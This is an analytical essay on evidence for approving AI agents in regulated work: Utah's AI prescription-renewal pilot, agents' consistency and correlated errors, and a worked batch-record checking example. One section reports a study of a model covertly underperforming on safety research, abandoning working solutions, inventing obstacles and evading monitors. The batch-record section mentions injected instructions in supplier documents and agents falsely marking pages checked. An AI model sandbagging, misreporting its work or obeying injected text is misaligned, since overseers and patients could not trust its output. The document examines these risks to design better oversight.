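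### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further than either. A 2024 state law allows its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to suspend particular requirements for a company while it tests an AI product. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot, and the service began in January 2026. State and federal law do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

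Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the state's licensing division promises not to take action over unlicensed practice as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms. The state made no finding of equal safety, and patients can still sue.

A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves his or her identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label.
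2. The software checks a prescription database for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a doctor takes over.
3. The software asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent laboratory tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines, then either renews the medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

The software is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. Its list of 191 medicines still includes some that need care, such as the blood thinner apixaban.

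#### Review stages and pass marks

Doctors review fewer cases as Doctronic's pilot proceeds. Utah later made a similar agreement with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce has published numerical pass marks for Legion, whereas Doctronic's agreement lists what to measure but sets no pass marks.

| Stage | Cases | Review by doctors | Pass mark, Doctronic | Pass mark, Legion |
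|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every case, before the pharmacy gets the prescription | None | Over 98% agreement |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every case, afterwards | None | Over 99% agreement |
| 3 | All later cases | Monthly sample (5–10% for Doctronic) | None | None given |

The second stage may be weaker than this. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10 per cent of cases in that stage, although the agreement requires doctors to review every case.

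Even meeting Legion's pass marks would be only modest evidence of safety. In the first stage, doctors can disagree with the software in at most 4 of 250 cases. Software that doctors would disagree with 3 per cent of the time has about a one in eight chance of staying within that limit. And if 250 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2 per cent.

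#### The first results

In May 2026 the state published Doctronic's results for the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97 per cent of the time. Doctors agreed with 69 per cent of the software's refusals and considered the rest too cautious.

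The 97 per cent figure is biased in the software's favour because it counts a renewal as correct if either doctor accepts it. Renewals that the first doctor approved never went to a second doctor, so a second opinion could only raise the score.

The agreement rate also needs a baseline. If the 69 per cent applies to all the refusals, doctors agreed with about 85 of every 100 decisions and would have approved about 74 of every 100 requests straight away. A program that approved everything would then have agreed with them about 74 per cent of the time. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and were judging decisions the software had already made, which makes agreement easier. It would be a fairer test if doctors decided before seeing the software's answer.

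State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the state showed its medical board, reports that doctors agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. If so, a human doctor might miss Legion's 98 per cent mark, at least for the medicines Doctronic handles. It would make more sense to measure how often two doctors agree and require the software to come within a fixed margin of that rate.

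None of these figures measures harm to patients. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's own analyses rated the disagreements between its software and the doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses, and the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Doctors were still approving every renewal, so the lack of incidents is little evidence of how safe the software would be without them. A trial could randomly assign patients to the software or to ordinary renewals and compare hospital visits and lapses in treatment.

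Fierce Healthcare reported in August that the pilot was still in its first stage. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told the publication that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would help patients whose renewals the software refuses unnecessarily, but the 91 per cent agreement was measured on the more cautious version, so the company would have to measure it again.

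#### The critics

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on April 20 that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which called for an immediate suspension. The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor still reviewed every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation*, 2026). That answer is good only for the first stage. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

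The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board in June to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

A more specific dispute is over what the software should be compared with. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the software should need the patient's existing health record. It weighed the advantages of the record against the information that doctors usually have when they renew a prescription. Software without the record may be no worse than a busy doctor who approves a request without opening the file, but it lacks something important compared with the patient's own doctor, who remembers last year's kidney trouble. The state has since listed improved requirements on health records and continuity of care among its changes to the pilot, and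 it has also removed one drug.

In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, health law professor Michelle Mello considers most of the medicines low risk but warns of "scope creep." Her warning is supported by Utah's addition of three pilots in October 2026, including one for initial acne prescriptions, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). An initial prescription requires a diagnosis, while a renewal relies on an existing one, so evidence about renewals doesn't carry over to initial prescriptions. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state did bring in outside evaluators.

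Doctronic's own 12 months would have run out around October 24, 2026, unless the office granted the single extension that the agreement allows.

### Four difficulties with agents

Some of the evidence problems in Utah would arise with any new way of renewing prescriptions. Language models add four more.

#### Uneven consistency

An agent can handle a case correctly and then get a nearly identical one wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. They averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

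Random mistakes could explain much of a drop like this, since a model that makes them on 3 per cent of tries gets five tries in a row right only 86 per cent of the time. Running an agent several times and comparing the answers would catch many of these mistakes, but not the ones the model makes every time. A developer should therefore test each case several times, with small changes such as a different layout or a worse scan, and report how often the agent is right on a single try and how often it is right on every try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, which matters for any job that involves reading labels or handwriting.

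#### Errors shared with the checker

A second check adds most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Having people work separately does not guarantee this. In a 1980s software engineering experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written independently to the same specification and ran a million tests on each. More than one program failed on 1,255 of the tests, far more than unrelated mistakes would have produced.

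Language models also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so using another company's model for the check helps only partly. Doctronic's proposal to Utah includes a language model that reviews every patient conversation. The protection this adds depends on how often the reviewing model misses what the first model missed.

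#### Worse work that goes unreported

Approval tests assume that a system works as well in service as in the test. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a case where the quality of a model's work depended on how staff described the task. On matched coding tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16 per cent when it was framed as research on AI capabilities. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

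OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts, and nothing suggests that a model would have such doubts about a tablet's batch record. The finding still undermines the common safeguard of asking the agent to report what it did. A human inspector can also skip pages and sign anyway, but people know roughly how that happens and what to look for. To check an agent, a tester has to slip known errors into its ordinary work, with nothing to mark them as a test.

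#### Frequent model changes

A firm that uses an agent often rents the underlying model from another company, which can replace it at short notice. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested two versions of GPT-4 from 2023, three months apart. The product name stayed the same, but accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent. Newer models can still get worse in ways customers would not expect. In OpenAI's study, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between the two kinds of research.

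Comparing every update with the first approved version prevents a slow decline, but a firm can't run the original on new cases once the supplier has withdrawn it. The firm should at least save the original's answers on a fixed set of test cases. Better still, it can get a contract that keeps one version available for a stated period and requires notice before any change.

### A licence, a signature and someone answerable

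An agent could match a professional's accuracy and still not serve every purpose of the rule. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". Tests can measure judgement and the use of context to some extent, but accountability depends on what happens to somebody after a mistake.

A licence keeps out people who have not passed the exams, lets a state board remove those who turn out to be careless or dishonest, and gives a professional a reason to refuse an employer's instruction. A company can withdraw a faulty agent, but the agent has no career to lose, so the company has to bear the consequences instead.

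In Utah, a prescription renewed by AI can carry the name of a doctor employed or contracted by Doctronic. The state has promised not to discipline that doctor merely for being named, provided he or she has no direct contact with the patient. This is fair to a doctor who had no part in the decision, but the name on the prescription no longer identifies the person answerable for it. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, and injured patients keep their right to sue, but Mello points out that the courts have not yet worked out who is liable. One idea in the state's slides is to license the software itself, with training that the FDA has evaluated, a supervised "digital residency" and continuing enforcement.

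FDA rules require each electronic signature to be unique to one individual, so an agent can log its check but cannot sign for it. A manager could sign instead, but the signature would mean very little if the manager had to approve 400 results an hour. It makes more sense for a named person to answer for the agent's performance as a whole, with the authority to switch it off and enough time to examine its work. In that case, the claim to a regulator should state that no person has checked each record individually.

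### A worked example: the second check of batch records

Suppose a factory makes 2,000 batches of tablets a year. Software that uses a language model turns operators' notes and instrument readings into a batch record. An employee then compares the record with the original readings and the approved instructions before the quality unit decides whether to release the batch. The manufacturer wants an agent to take over this check.

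US law currently blocks the plan. Clause 211.68(c) requires a person to check what the equipment did, and in 2008 FDA specifically rejected letting equipment perform and check the same step. The factory would need FDA to change the rule. Until then, it could legally run the agent alongside the employee, which would produce the evidence for a change.

#### Functions

The employee does more than compare numbers, as a list of functions drawn up in the usual way would show.

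| What the employee does | How to test it | Who would do it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Finds wrong or missing entries | Share of known errors flagged | Agent |
| Notices that an entry is within limits but odd | Share of odd records flagged | Agent, with a person reviewing trends |
| Asks the operator what happened | Time from flag to answer | A person |
| Holds back a doubtful batch | Every flagged batch stays in the factory until someone resolves it | Software lock, which only a person can release |
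| Signs for the check and answers for it | No measurement | A named quality manager |

The agent can check only what is in the files. If an operator took an ingredient from the wrong container and entered the right name, the record and the readings would agree. So a second person still has to stand at the scales and look at the label.

#### Comparator

The baseline is the employee's check as it works in practice. Suppose 1 per cent of records contain an error, the employee misses 10 per cent of those, and the employee's mistakes are unrelated to the software's. Then 1 record in 1,000 gets past the check with an error, or two a year in this factory.

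Now suppose the manufacturer builds the agent on the same model that writes the records, and it misses 50 per cent of the errors. Then 5 records in 1,000 get through with errors, or ten a year. Even an otherwise good agent can miss this many. If 44 per cent of the errors come from a weakness that both programs share, such as misreading a handwritten 7 as a 1, the agent misses all of those. Even if it catches 90 per cent of the others, it misses about 50 per cent in total.

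An ordinary test could miss this. If the developer's staff invent the test errors, few of those errors will involve the shared weakness, and the agent will appear to miss about 10 per cent, as the employee does. The test has to use errors that the record-writing software made, which the factory can collect from past corrections and from a careful independent review of records that passed.

#### Margin

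The manufacturer might propose a margin of two percentage points, which would let the agent miss up to 12 per cent of errors. At that limit, 1.2 records in every 1,000 would get through with an error instead of 1. The paired test described earlier for factory parts would need about 2,630 faulty records to show that the agent stays within this margin, if the agent and the employee disagree on a tenth of them. The factory produces 20 a year, so waiting for real errors would take more than 130 years. The manufacturer would have to pool records with other factories, reuse old ones and plant errors in copies. A five-point margin would need only about 420 faulty records, but it would let the number of errors that get through rise by half.

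The proposal also needs a limit on false alarms. If the agent flags 5 per cent of the 1,980 sound records each year, staff will deal with 99 false alarms and about 18 real ones. They may well start to dismiss flags without looking, and would then miss real problems even when the agent detects them.

#### New hazards

If the company uses the agent in 20 factories, one weakness affects them all on the same day. The agent could also follow text in a scanned supplier document as an instruction, for example to treat a missing certificate as present. Operators might take less care if they believe the software catches everything. The agent could record a page as checked without examining it.

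Several measures would reduce these risks. Ordinary software, with no language model, can do the arithmetic and compare entries with their limits. The agent can be required to cite the exact reading behind each entry it accepts, so that a person can check a sample quickly. Before the agent is approved, testers can try to mislead it with hostile documents. If the factory keeps the employee's check on the types of entry that the two programs tend to misread, it avoids the worst of the shared errors but gives up part of the saving.

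#### After approval

Checking a sample of finished records, as Utah plans to do with renewals, works poorly when errors are rare. Suppose a person rechecks 5 per cent of this factory's records, or 100 a year. Even if 5 records in 1,000 get through with an error, the sample will include an error only about once every two years.

Planted errors give a much faster warning. Suppose testers put ten errors a month into copies of real records that the agent can't distinguish from ordinary work, and keep the copies out of release decisions. An agent that misses 10 per cent of errors will miss four or more of the ten in about 1.3 per cent of months. One that misses 50 per cent will do so in 83 per cent of months. The factory could return the check to people as soon as the agent misses four in a month. It would also repeat the full approval test whenever the supplier changes the model, or the factory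 changes the record format or adds a product.

### What would defeat the claim

The most damaging result would be a high miss rate on the real errors made by the record-writing software. If the agent misses clearly more than 12 per cent of those, the claim fails, however well it does on invented errors or other kinds of error, because the records in this factory contain the errors that its own software makes.

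The claim also fails if the agent does worse on planted errors in daily work than it did in the approval test, by more than chance would explain, because the test would no longer be evidence about the agent in service. It also fails if the supplier can change the model without telling the factory, because nobody could say which system the evidence applies to.

The case for the agent can also fail for reasons unrelated to the score. If nobody with the power to hold a batch has agreed to be accountable for the agent, the factory has dropped a function of the old check without replacing it. If the agent can see only the finished record and not the original readings, it can find entries that contradict each other but not a wrong number that looks plausible.

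Finally, the 10 per cent figure for the employee may be wrong. If careful measurement shows that employees miss only 4 per cent of errors, an agent that misses 10 per cent lets through two and a half times as many. The factory should therefore measure its employees' miss rate before it tests the agent, using the same kinds of error and without telling them which records are part of the test.
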